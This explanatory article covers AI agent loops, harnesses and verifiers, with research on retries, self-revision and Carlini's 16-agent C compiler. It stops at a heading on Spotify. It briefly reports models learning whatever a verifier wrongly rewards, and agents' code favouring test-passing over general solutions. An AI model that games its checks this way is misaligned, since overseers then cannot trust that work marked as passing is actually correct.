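# Agent loops, automatic checks and the spread of AI agents beyond software

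## What is an agent loop?

An agent loop is a cycle in which a large language model chooses an action, an ordinary program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model for its next choice. The loop turns a system that only writes text into an AI agent, which can search files, run commands, fill in web forms or query a database. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work this way and started as tools for programmers.

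Without a loop, a model answers once. If a user asks it to fix a program, it reads the text they pasted in, writes a corrected version and stops. It cannot open a file the user forgot to include or test the corrected version. The user has to run the code, copy any error message back and ask again, steps that an agent loop would automate.

A model can solve many more problems in a loop than in a single answer. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, in which a fix counts only if the project's tests pass afterwards. For the single answer, a search program picked out files that looked relevant and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote a fix, which solved 1.31% of the problems. In a loop, the same model solved 12.47%, but the average cost per solved problem rose from 13 cents to $1.59.

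Only part of that gain came from the loop itself. On a subset of 300 problems, the team also tested a loop with a plain command line. The single answer solved 2.67% of the problems, the plain loop 11%, and the loop with an interface designed for models 18%. So a little over half of the improvement came from letting the model act and see the results, and the rest came from the better interface. The plain loop's score depended partly on a worked demonstration in its prompt; without one, it solved 7.33%.

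### One bug, turn by turn

Suppose a web shop's product page crashes when a product has no reviews. A developer describes the problem in an issue report, adds a test that reproduces the crash, and asks an agent to fix it. A test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with the expected one. All of a project's tests together are its test suite.

In the first turn, the model requests the issue report, and the program returns the text. In the second, it searches the project for "average rating" and gets back three matching files. In the third, it opens the most likely file and finds a function that divides the sum of the ratings by their number, which means dividing by zero for a product with no reviews. In the fourth, it edits the function to return 0 when there are no reviews.

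The model then runs the test suite. Of 42 tests, 41 pass, including the new one, so the crash is gone. The remaining test fails with a message that the shop's search page received 0 instead of an empty value. The page needs the empty value to list unrated products separately from badly rated ones. The issue report didn't mention the search page. In the sixth turn the model changes its edit to return an empty value, and in the seventh it runs the suite again and all 42 tests pass. The eighth turn is a short message describing the fix. The program stops because this message requests no further action.

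A turn is one pass through the loop. Anthropic's developer documentation uses the word this way and also counts the closing message as a turn. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) instead uses "turn" for everything between a user's request and the final reply, which may include hundreds of actions.

The program that runs all this can be very short:

```
history = [instructions, tool_list, task]
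for turn in range(max_turns):
    reply = model(history)
    history.append(reply)
    if not reply.tool_request:
        return reply.text
    result = run_if_allowed(reply.tool_request)
    history.append(result)
```

Real products have more code, but the core loop can still be short. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agent programs and finds variations on this cycle in all of them. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model a single tool, the command line.

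The listing has no step for running tests. The test suite is just another command that the model may or may not run, and the loop ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not any tests have passed. In this basic form, the model can ignore a failed check unless extra code enforces the result.

### The harness

That machinery is part of the harness, the software that surrounds the model and runs the loop. Barbaste and colleagues define the harness as everything in an agent except the model.

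Tools are the actions the model can request. Each has a description that the model reads and code that the harness runs on request. A poorly designed tool can make an agent perform worse than it would without the tool. When Yang and colleagues gave their agent a search tool that showed results one at a time, as a text editor does for a person, the agent tended to page through every match until it had used up its budget. It solved 12% of the 300 problems with this tool, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool.

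Context management is needed because a model remembers nothing between calls. The harness has to send the whole history again at every turn, and the history has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. Long tasks overflow it. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness has a model summarize the history once it passes some threshold, then continues from the summary. Seven of the eleven programs that Barbaste and colleagues examined do this. Others start again with an empty window or trim the history as they go. Keeping more history does not always help. SWE-agent shortened all but the last five results to a single line each, and its score fell from 18% to 15% when it kept the full history instead. Summaries also lose information, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be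 lost.

Saved notes get around part of that problem. They are files on disk that hold a project's conventions or a record of what the agent has already tried, and the harness loads them at the start of a session. Claude Code, for instance, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes it has written, whichever comes first.

Permissions determine which actions the harness runs immediately, which need a person's approval and which it refuses. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message as the result of its action and typically tries another approach. Many harnesses also confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine. Claude Code copies each file before editing it so that the user can restore the earlier version. Being able to undo changes makes trial and error much safer with text files than in most other settings. Anthropic points out that these copies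 cannot undo an agent's actions on a remote database or a live service.

A verifier is anything that checks whether a piece of work is acceptable. In the web shop example, it was the test suite. It could also be a program that checks mathematical proofs, a second language model, or a person.

The stopping rule determines when the loop ends. In the simplest case, the loop ends when the model judges the work finished. Harnesses also cap turns or spending so that the loop can't run forever. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, allows 100 turns by default and aborts after five identical tool calls in a row. Some harnesses also keep the agent from stopping too soon by requiring its work to pass a verifier's check. Hermes, a harness from Nous Research, rejects a final answer if the agent has changed code without fresh evidence that it works. In Claude Code, the user can set a goal with a command,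 and a separate model then checks whether the goal has been met each time the agent tries to stop.

A rule of this kind works only as well as the goal can be checked. Belcic and Stryker (2026), in *What is loop engineering?*, give "Make my website load faster" as an example of a goal too vague to determine when the loop should stop. In a similar but checkable example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent works until the home page scores 90 or above on Lighthouse, an automatic scoring tool for web pages, or until it has tried five times.

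### What a verifier is used for

The same test suite can do three different jobs, and people can easily confuse them when arguing about whether a field "has" a verifier.

In the web shop, the verifier gave feedback during the work. Its message helped far more than a bare "fail" would have, because it mentioned a search page that the model had not discovered.

A verifier can also select among finished attempts. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* suggests having agents write three separate solutions to a bug and having a judge review them. The verifier only has to pick good work over bad, without explaining its choice, but producing the rejected attempts also costs money.

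Lastly, a verifier can supply the reward during training. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1, the model behind the first version of its Codex agent, on real coding tasks using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A verifier used this way must be able to run an enormous number of times without a person present. Its mistakes are also the hardest to contain, because the model may learn to produce whatever the verifier wrongly rewards.

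A field may have a verifier that suits one of these jobs but not the others. For example, a senior lawyer who reads a contract at the end of the week can choose the better of two drafts, but she can't comment on every turn of a loop that takes forty turns an hour, or grade a million drafts for training.

### From ReAct to "loop engineering"

The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had a model alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and observing the result. In one experiment the actions were simple Wikipedia look-ups. Compared with reasoning alone, the loop did better at checking factual claims (60.9% correct against 56.3%) and slightly worse at questions that require combining several articles (27.4% against 29.4%). In hand-checked samples of failures on those questions, invented facts accounted for 56% of failures without look-ups and none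 with look-ups. But faulty reasoning rose from 16% of failures to 47% with look-ups, and one frequent error was repeating the same steps without making progress.

A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributed ReAct's success in tasks such as the text game AlfWorld to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the problem at hand, and concluded that interleaving thoughts with actions contributed nothing. This is a serious objection to ReAct's prompting method, but it leaves open whether a model benefits from seeing the results of its actions, as today's agents still do.

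SWE-agent brought the loop to whole software projects in 2024, and products followed the next year. Anthropic released Claude Code on 24 February 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). In May, OpenAI launched Codex, an agent that works on many tasks in parallel, each in its own sandbox.

By 2026 attention had moved to the software around the model. Barbaste and colleagues date the phrase "harness engineering" to February of that year. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), published the same month, describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any of the code by hand. The engineers instead spent their time on the agents' documentation, automatic rules and ways to see whether a change had worked.

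It is less clear how much an elaborate harness adds. In spring 2026, the 100-line mini-SWE-agent had a reported score of at least 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the benchmark. The reported scores for other agents were 72.7% for Claude Code, 69.1% for Codex and 77.6% for the much larger OpenHands. These scores come from different models and dates, so they cannot isolate the harness's effect, but they suggest that a simple loop can perform well on tasks of this kind.

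The term "loop engineering" came into use in June 2026. It means building an outer loop that starts agents, checks their work and sends them back to work, so that a person doesn't have to write each prompt. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent program OpenClaw, told programmers, "You should be designing loops that prompt your agents." The engineer Addy Osmani, who helped popularise the term, was more cautious. He thought the quality of his own product would suffer if he left everything to automated loops.

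### A hypothesis about checking

Osmani also gave a reason for separating the agent that writes from the agent that checks. The loop runs while nobody is looking, so "a verifier you actually trust is the only reason you can walk away". Stretched a little, the remark becomes an explanation of why agents took hold in programming before other work. The explanation contains three claims:

1. Agent loops need a good verifier to pay off, meaning one that is cheap enough to run again and again and seldom wrong.
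2. Software has such a verifier and most other work does not.
3. This difference explains why the use of agents has stayed narrow.

Each of these claims could be false while the others hold. ReAct provides some evidence against the claim that loops need a verifier. Fetching paragraphs from Wikipedia improved fact-checking, even though those paragraphs contained no assessment of the agent's work. Perhaps a loop helps whenever the agent gets useful information from its environment, whether or not that information includes an assessment of its work.

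The claim about software is also less obvious than it looks. Lopopolo reports that as the agents produced more code, the team's capacity for human quality assurance became the bottleneck, so the engineers gave the agents access to the running application's screens and logs. They had to build much of their verifier themselves. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through code, still lists verification with incomplete feedback as an open problem.

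Even if both of the other claims are right, the narrow spread of agents could have other causes. Models may be better at code than at other work. Programmers build tools for themselves first. A bad edit to a file is easier to reverse than a payment sent to the wrong account, and in some professions the law requires a named person to answer for the result. Showing that checking is hard outside software would therefore not prove that this difficulty limits the spread of agents.

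## When does another attempt improve the result?

Simple probability partly explains why agent loops are said to need a good verifier to improve results. An agent can take more steps towards a goal, start the task afresh, or revise an existing draft. More steps bring more chances to go wrong. A fresh start is another chance to get the task right, but someone or something has to recognise the right result. A revision may fix wrong work or spoil right work.

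### Long chains of steps

Suppose a task takes n steps, all of which must be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, regardless of the earlier steps. It then completes the task with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) and a hundred-step task less than 1% of the time. To have an even chance of completing the hundred-step task, it needs about 99.3% per step.

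The philosopher Toby Ord applied a continuous version of this formula to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used measurements from METR, an organisation that estimates the length of task an agent can complete with 50% success, where length is the time the task takes a human. If an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human work, that length is a half-life, like a radioactive isotope's. The agent would then have an 80% chance of success on tasks about a third as long. For example, an agent that completes half of two-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take just under 40 minutes.

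Ord has since changed his mind, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. But Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves of success against task length cannot show this. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 80%. An agent gets through the first ten steps 51% of the time, and the runs that do so get through the next ten 82% of the time. The agent seems to grow more reliable because most runs on hard tasks have already failed, even though the chance of failure per step never changes within any task.

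Zhao compared repeated runs of the same tasks. No model showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate, and for five models in one release of METR's data the rate seemed to rise. The apparent rise depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, so the question is still open.

Measured scores fall both above and below pⁿ. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), ten models averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on tasks about four times as long, where pⁿ predicts only about 34% from the short-task average. One of the ten, Qwen3 30B, scored 22.2% on the longer tasks, below the predicted 33.0%. The paper's explanation is that agents persist in a mistake instead of recovering from it, but pⁿ already assumes that they never recover. A score below pⁿ therefore suggests that individual steps fail more often in longer tasks. This reading fits another result in the paper, that GLM-4.5 Air ended 1%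 of short runs and 25% of very long ones before completing the first subtask.

Agents can score above pⁿ because they can recover from errors, as in the web shop, where a test exposed the agent's faulty first fix. A check in the middle of a chain catches an error before later steps build on it.

Even a simple vote among repeated answers can improve the result. If an agent that gets 95% of steps right answers each step three times and follows the majority, its accuracy rises to 99.3% per step, and its chance of getting ten steps in a row right rises from 60% to 93%. This takes three times as many model calls, and the errors have to be independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the solution takes over a million moves. The system sampled at least three answers for every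 move, chose among them by vote, and finished without an error.

So a long chain of steps can become reliable without an outside verifier. The puzzle suits voting unusually well, though, because each move is tiny and has one right answer, and a program can instantly tell whether two answers agree. A program can't compare drafts of a legal brief by simple matching, because no two will be the same word for word.

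### Fresh attempts

If an agent solves a task with probability p per attempt, and the attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 30%, that probability is 83% for five attempts and 97% for ten.

Repeated attempts are seldom independent. The agent in *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) succeeded on about 62% of tasks at the first attempt, 70% after two attempts and 79% after five. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 86% after two and above 99% after five. After the third attempt, its new plans mostly recycled old ones. METR's data show a similar pattern. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

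Even when one of the attempts is right, the verifier has to pick it out. Let TPR be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts, which is its false acceptance rate. If the agent keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

```
      p · TPR
─────────────────────────
p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR
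```

This formula does not include the number of attempts. A rejected attempt leaves the agent where it started, so an answer accepted on the next attempt is just as likely to be right. With p = 30% again, if a verifier accepts 99% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, 89% of accepted answers are right. If it accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, only 36% are. More attempts would not raise either figure. The share reaches 100% only with a verifier that never accepts wrong work, such as a sound proof checker.

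Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on small Python exercises. They used each exercise's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger hidden set of tests to judge whether solutions were correct. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested.

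They also found that answers accepted on later attempts are less likely to be right. The formula above describes a single task, but an agent usually faces a mixture of easy and hard ones, and each rejection makes it more likely that the current task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues built a small model of this, using rates they had measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the agent solves those 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The verifier accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right 84% of the time on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third.

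If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the agent should therefore give up after two attempts, even when computing is free. When the team treated a wrong acceptance as four times as harmful and used real samples, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown. The models were weak by today's standards and the tests were not thorough, so the exact numbers will not hold elsewhere. The argument still applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong work.

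### Revising a draft

An agent that revises keeps what it has already done, which makes revision cheaper than starting again. It also puts good work at risk. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe a loop of checking and revising with four numbers:

- r₀, the false acceptance rate: the chance that the verifier passes wrong work (the same as FPR).
- r₁, the false rejection rate: the chance that the verifier fails right work (1 − TPR).
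- a, the repair rate: the chance that a revision makes wrong work right.
- b, the damage rate: the chance that a revision makes right work wrong.

Let Q be the share of work that is right. If the agent revises everything in every round, whatever the verifier's verdict, the share after one round is:

```
Q_next = Q · (1 − b) + (1 − Q) · a
```

The first term is work that was right and stays right after the revision, and the second is work that was wrong and gets fixed. The share of work that is right stops changing when repairs and damage balance, at Q = a/(a + b), where a is the repair rate and b is the damage rate. With a repair rate of 30% and a damage rate of 10%, the share settles at 75%. Repeated revision therefore raises a share that starts at 40% and lowers one that starts at 90%.

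*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) states the same balance as a break-even rule. One round of revision helps only if the repair rate is more than Q/(1 − Q) times the damage rate, where Q is the share of the work that was right before revision. If 75% was right, the repair rate must be more than three times the damage rate. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times, because little wrong work is left to repair.

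The rates at which a model repairs wrong answers and spoils right ones are not fixed properties of the model. Reitich gave two small models the same 500 arithmetic problems and let each see the other's worked solution before answering again. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 repaired 32 wrong answers and spoiled 114 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral, after seeing Llama's solutions, repaired 263 and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

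#### When the pass rate misleads

A person running such a loop can see how much work passes the verifier but can't see how much is right. The pass rate is (1 − r₁)Q + r₀(1 − Q), where Q is the share of work that is right, r₁ is the false rejection rate and r₀ is the false acceptance rate. As long as the error rates stay fixed and the verifier does better than chance, the pass rate rises and falls with Q. But a revision that fixes what the verifier flagged without solving the underlying problem can make wrong work harder to detect. For example, if Q falls from 70% to 50% while false acceptance rises from 30% to 80% and false rejection stays at 10%, the pass rate climbs from 72% to 85%.

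Wu and colleagues documented such a case. A small model correctly worked out a charge of $75, but the answer received only four of the verifier's eight votes. The reviser then worked from a corrupted copy of the problem, in which the charge applied every 17 minutes instead of every 10. It changed the answer to $40, which received six of the eight votes.

In the harsh setting, the team deliberately gave the reviser altered numbers or conditions, while the verifier saw the original problem. This setup is artificial, but an agent working from a faulty summary of its own history would be in a similar position. On school-level maths problems with the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, the damage rate in the first round was 79% and the repair rate was 32%. Five forced revisions lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 11.6%. In the favourable setting, where the reviser saw the uncorrupted problem, the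 damage rate was 2% and the repair rate was 42%, and five forced revisions raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%.

Both results are lower than the first-round rates imply (about 29% in the harsh setting and 94% in the favourable one). Later rounds evidently repaired less or damaged more, perhaps because earlier rounds had already fixed the easy mistakes. So a/(a + b) is a better guide to the direction of change than to the final level.

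The team proposes estimating the chance that the current draft is right and revising only while that chance is below a/(a + b). In the harsh setting this gave 72.2%, which is within the noise of the 70.0% from never revising, so the rule prevented harm but added little. It failed badly with a verifier that could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, ending at 22.3% when the unrevised first drafts scored 80.3%. With the same verifier, a cruder rule that replaced the old draft only if a new one won at least five more of the eight votes kept accuracy at 79.3%.

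### A loop that stops when the work passes

Many harnesses revise only work that the verifier has rejected and stop as soon as something passes. Suppose such a loop has no round limit. Let V be the chance that it ends with right work when the current draft is right, and I the chance that it ends with right work when the current draft is wrong:

```
V = (1 − r₁) + r₁ · [(1 − b) · V + b · I]
I = (1 − r₀) · [a · V + (1 − a) · I]
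```

The verifier accepts a correct draft with probability 1 − r₁, which ends the loop. If it rejects the draft, the revision either keeps it correct or makes it wrong, and the loop continues. The verifier rejects a wrong draft with probability 1 − r₀, which gives the loop a chance to correct it. If the verifier accepts a wrong draft, the loop ends with wrong work.

The inputs below are illustrative. Both columns start with 30% of drafts correct and use the same reviser, which has a repair rate of 30% and a damage rate of 10%.

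| | Strict test | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance, r₀ | 5% | 60% |
| False rejection, r₁ | 1% | 20% |
| Ends right after a right first draft, V | almost 100% | 98% |
| Ends right after a wrong first draft, I | 85% | 16% |
| Ends right overall | 90% | 41% |

The lenient judge does most of its harm at the first check, where it accepts 60% of the wrong drafts. As a result, 42% of all tasks end with a wrong draft before the reviser does anything. Even a reviser that repaired every wrong draft it received without damaging any correct ones could not raise the success rate above 58%. Doubling the repair rate to 60% raises the success rate only from 41% to 49%.

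The repair rate matters more with the strict test. If it drops from 30% to 5%, the share of correct results falls from 90% to 64%, because wrong work now goes back to the test many times and has a 5% chance of passing each time. A test that looks strict when used once can therefore be much too lenient when a loop repeats it.

Everything that leaves this loop has passed, so the final pass rate is 100% in both columns. This figure is even more misleading when the first drafts are good. If 95% of them are right, the lenient judge initially passes 79% of the work. The loop raises the pass rate to 100%, but the share of work that is right falls from 95% to 94%. A limit on the number of rounds would leave some tasks visibly unfinished, which is often better than wrongly marking them as done.

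### Revision without outside feedback

The simplest way to revise is to ask the model to look at its answer again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on the models of the time in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

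Earlier papers had reported gains from the same methods. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to experimenters using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop. When they did the same, GPT-4's score also rose, to 97.5%, because the model had no chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Other gains came from a first prompt that lacked the full instructions. In one writing task, the model scored 81.8% when the first prompt included them, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

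In GPT-4's first round on the maths sample, its number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich later calculated that the model must have changed between eight and 17 right answers to wrong ones, since only nine answers were wrong to begin with. Even a good reviser can gain very little from such a high starting score.

Newer results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models revise their answers on three benchmarks. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school maths, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. Two of the models show how much the starting point matters:

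| | Llama 3.1 8B, maths | Llama 3.1 70B, reading |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Repair rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Damage rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model revised more carefully but still lost accuracy, because it started with far more right answers that revision could make wrong. The smaller model's gain may be partly due to a weak first prompt, as in the writing task.

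Zhang also tried a small program that predicts from the first answer whether a revision is worthwhile. For the model Qwen2.5-7B on reading comprehension, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On the questions about cause and correlation, the same approach kept another model at 56.1%, when always revising would have reached 83.7%. These exploratory results suggest that knowing when to leave an answer alone is a separate skill. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that some training methods made models correct themselves often but still produced lower final accuracy.

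Whether another attempt helps also depends on the kind of mistake. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model. After three rounds, GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors, while DeepSeek had levelled off at 20%. A model can catch an arithmetic error on a second look more easily than it can notice that it misread the whole problem. If that holds generally, better models will make fewer errors, but the ones they make will be harder for them to correct.

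Self-revision sometimes works. With the method in *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), several small models kept correcting wrong answers over repeated revisions and spoiled few right ones. But *RefineBench* (2025) gives little reason to rely on self-revision for open-ended work. On 1,000 problems from 11 fields, most models gained little from five rounds of revising alone and much more when told what was missing. Developers seem to have drawn the same conclusion. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that almost every new system bases its criticism on an outside signal, such as the result of running the code or looking something up.

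#### Training a model to check itself

Training can improve self-verification. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5 on maths at each of three sizes. One version learned to solve problems, and the other learned only to judge whether its own solutions were right. Both then judged another model's solutions.

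Training the smallest model to solve problems raised the accuracy of its judgements only from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training it to judge raised that accuracy to 62.3%. The versions trained only to judge also solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. The smallest scored 21.7% against 20.2%, and the largest 38.4% against 38.9%, while writing only about a quarter as much text.

The division between solving and judging was less clear in the largest model. Learning to solve raised the accuracy of its judgements from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as high as the 69.5% it reached from learning to judge. About three in ten verdicts were still wrong, which is a poor basis for an unattended loop. The training also depended on an outside program that compared each solution with a reference answer. This kind of self-verification moves the outside check into training, so a field without reference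 answers would need another source of labels.

In software, a model can also write and run its own tests, which gives it real feedback on what it chose to test. Another option is to have a separate judge model assess the result. Both methods add information but also introduce errors of their own.

### When the feedback is exact

Feedback from outside the model can help a great deal. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated reasoning puzzles into a formal logic language, and a solver ran the translations. The models averaged 54.6% without revisions and 78.0% when they could revise in response to the solver.

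*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a verifier that makes no errors is enough to make a loop work. The study gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check perfectly, such as using an exact number of words while keeping certain phrases. After each draft, the program listed every rule the text still broke, and the model could revise up to eight times.

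Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. On these tasks, exact feedback was almost always enough for the strongest models to succeed. It was not enough for most of the others, and size alone did not explain the difference. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, while Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large, averaged 56.0%. Llama kept its lead when Jiang and colleagues gave different models the same first drafts, so it was better at revising.

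When the team asked one Qwen model to make texts up to 10 words shorter or up to 20 words longer, the typical revision did not change the length. Across the three types of task, between 79% and 90% of failed runs repeated an earlier draft character for character. Runs that had started to repeat themselves were much less likely to succeed later.

Tool use shows a similar gap. In *CCTU* (2026), models received detailed feedback on the rules they had broken while using tools. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its errors, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 18.6%.

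These experiments separate false acceptance from the repair rate, which the verifier hypothesis tends to conflate. A perfect verifier reduces false acceptance to zero, so the loop never accepts wrong work as finished, but it does not by itself improve the repair rate. Agents could therefore still fail in a field that has an excellent automatic check, though their failures would be visible. The tasks were narrow, and counting words is a known weakness of language models, so the size of the gap may not apply to professional work.

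Clearing the conversation history only partly solves repetition. When two models began to repeat themselves on the word-count tasks, Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier conversation except for the current draft and its feedback. The models then became 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to produce something new at the next step, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 21.7% and 8.3%.

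## Why do agent loops work well in software?

In software, an agent can get exact feedback at almost every step, and its mistakes do little harm. Both advantages come mostly from tools that programmers made for themselves long before language models existed.

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run. If the code breaks the rules of the language, the compiler stops and reports the file, the line and the kind of error. A type checker finds mismatches, such as text where a function expects a number, without running the program. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) compared models that wrote solutions to small public programming exercises in one attempt with models that worked in a loop that returned the compiler's errors. With the loop, the share of Qwen 3's programs that compiled rose from 18.0% to 97.4%, the largest gain of any model. Repetition alone may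 explain part of the gain, since the loop allowed five attempts. A program that compiles can still do the wrong thing, and the researchers did not run the programs to check.

Tests can catch such mistakes, and many finish within seconds, so an agent can repeat them after every edit. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks from real projects. Two of them, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, spent 30% to 58% of their time on testing, building and automatic style checks. For all three models, runs that tested the code after the last edit had roughly double the odds of solving the task, even among runs of similar length. Testing did not necessarily cause the success, because a stuck agent is more likely to run out of time in the middle of an edit, before it can test the code.

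Experiments are also easy to run and undo in software. A harness can copy a whole project and the other software it needs into a container, which is a kind of sandbox, and discard the container afterwards. Git, the standard version control system, records every saved change, so anyone can restore an earlier state, merge changes that several people made in parallel, or see which lines an agent changed.

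Almost everything in software development is text, including error messages and the history of changes, so a model can handle nearly all of it through a command line. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that models skilled at using the command line did better and cost less when it was their only tool. Ready-made tools helped the models that used the command line badly.

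Programmers have also left a vast public record of past fixes. They usually submit a fix as a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it enters the project. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) points out that a well-made pull request contains a description of the problem, the changed code and tests that show whether the change works. Model developers can turn those three parts into a training exercise.

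### A C compiler written by 16 agents

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used nearly all of these advantages in an experiment described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026). He had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the C language from scratch, without internet access. The compiler had to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code, and the model calls cost just under $20,000.

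The harness was a simple script that started Claude Code with fixed instructions, waited for the session to end and started another, without limit. Each agent worked in its own container on its own copy of the project and sent finished changes to a shared Git repository. Carlini gave the agents no coordinator and no way to message each other. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only the first file, and the second agent had to pick another task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its task file.

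Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He wrote that the verifier had to be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". He collected existing test suites for compilers and designed new tests when he saw the agents make mistakes. To suit the model, he had the tests print only a few lines, which saved space in the context window, and put each error and its cause on one line so that a text search would find it.

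Left alone, the agents would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, which let it see whether its latest edit had broken something. Different agents got different samples, so together they covered the whole suite. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks to keep such changes out.

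The work was easy to divide at first, because many tests failed for unrelated reasons and each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite. Progress stopped when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Compiling it is one huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes.

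Carlini solved this problem with GCC, a long-established C compiler that can already compile the kernel. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it failed, the test could narrow down the fault by recompiling some of those files with GCC and trying again. Halving the number of suspect files each time would find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten tries. Each agent could now fix a different bug in a different file. Some files failed only in combination with another, and finding those pairs took a further search.

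The kernel had always been an accurate test, but it produced only one result for the whole, so the 16 agents could not divide the work. Using GCC as a reference let them test small groups of files separately. Few projects have such a reference, because few rebuild something that already exists in a finished and thoroughly tested form.

The agents' compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Some problems remained despite Carlini's efforts:

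- On ordinary PCs, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit start-up code no larger than 32 kilobytes. The agents' version came to more than 60, so their compiler calls GCC for this step.
- The agents' own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program that runs, were still buggy.
- The compiler could not build every project, and its output was less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations switched off.
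- New features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked.

The agents could not meet the size limit, even though it is about as exact as a check can be. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He compared the code to the early work of a strong undergraduate team and found design choices that favoured passing the tests over general solutions.

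### Spotify's production loop

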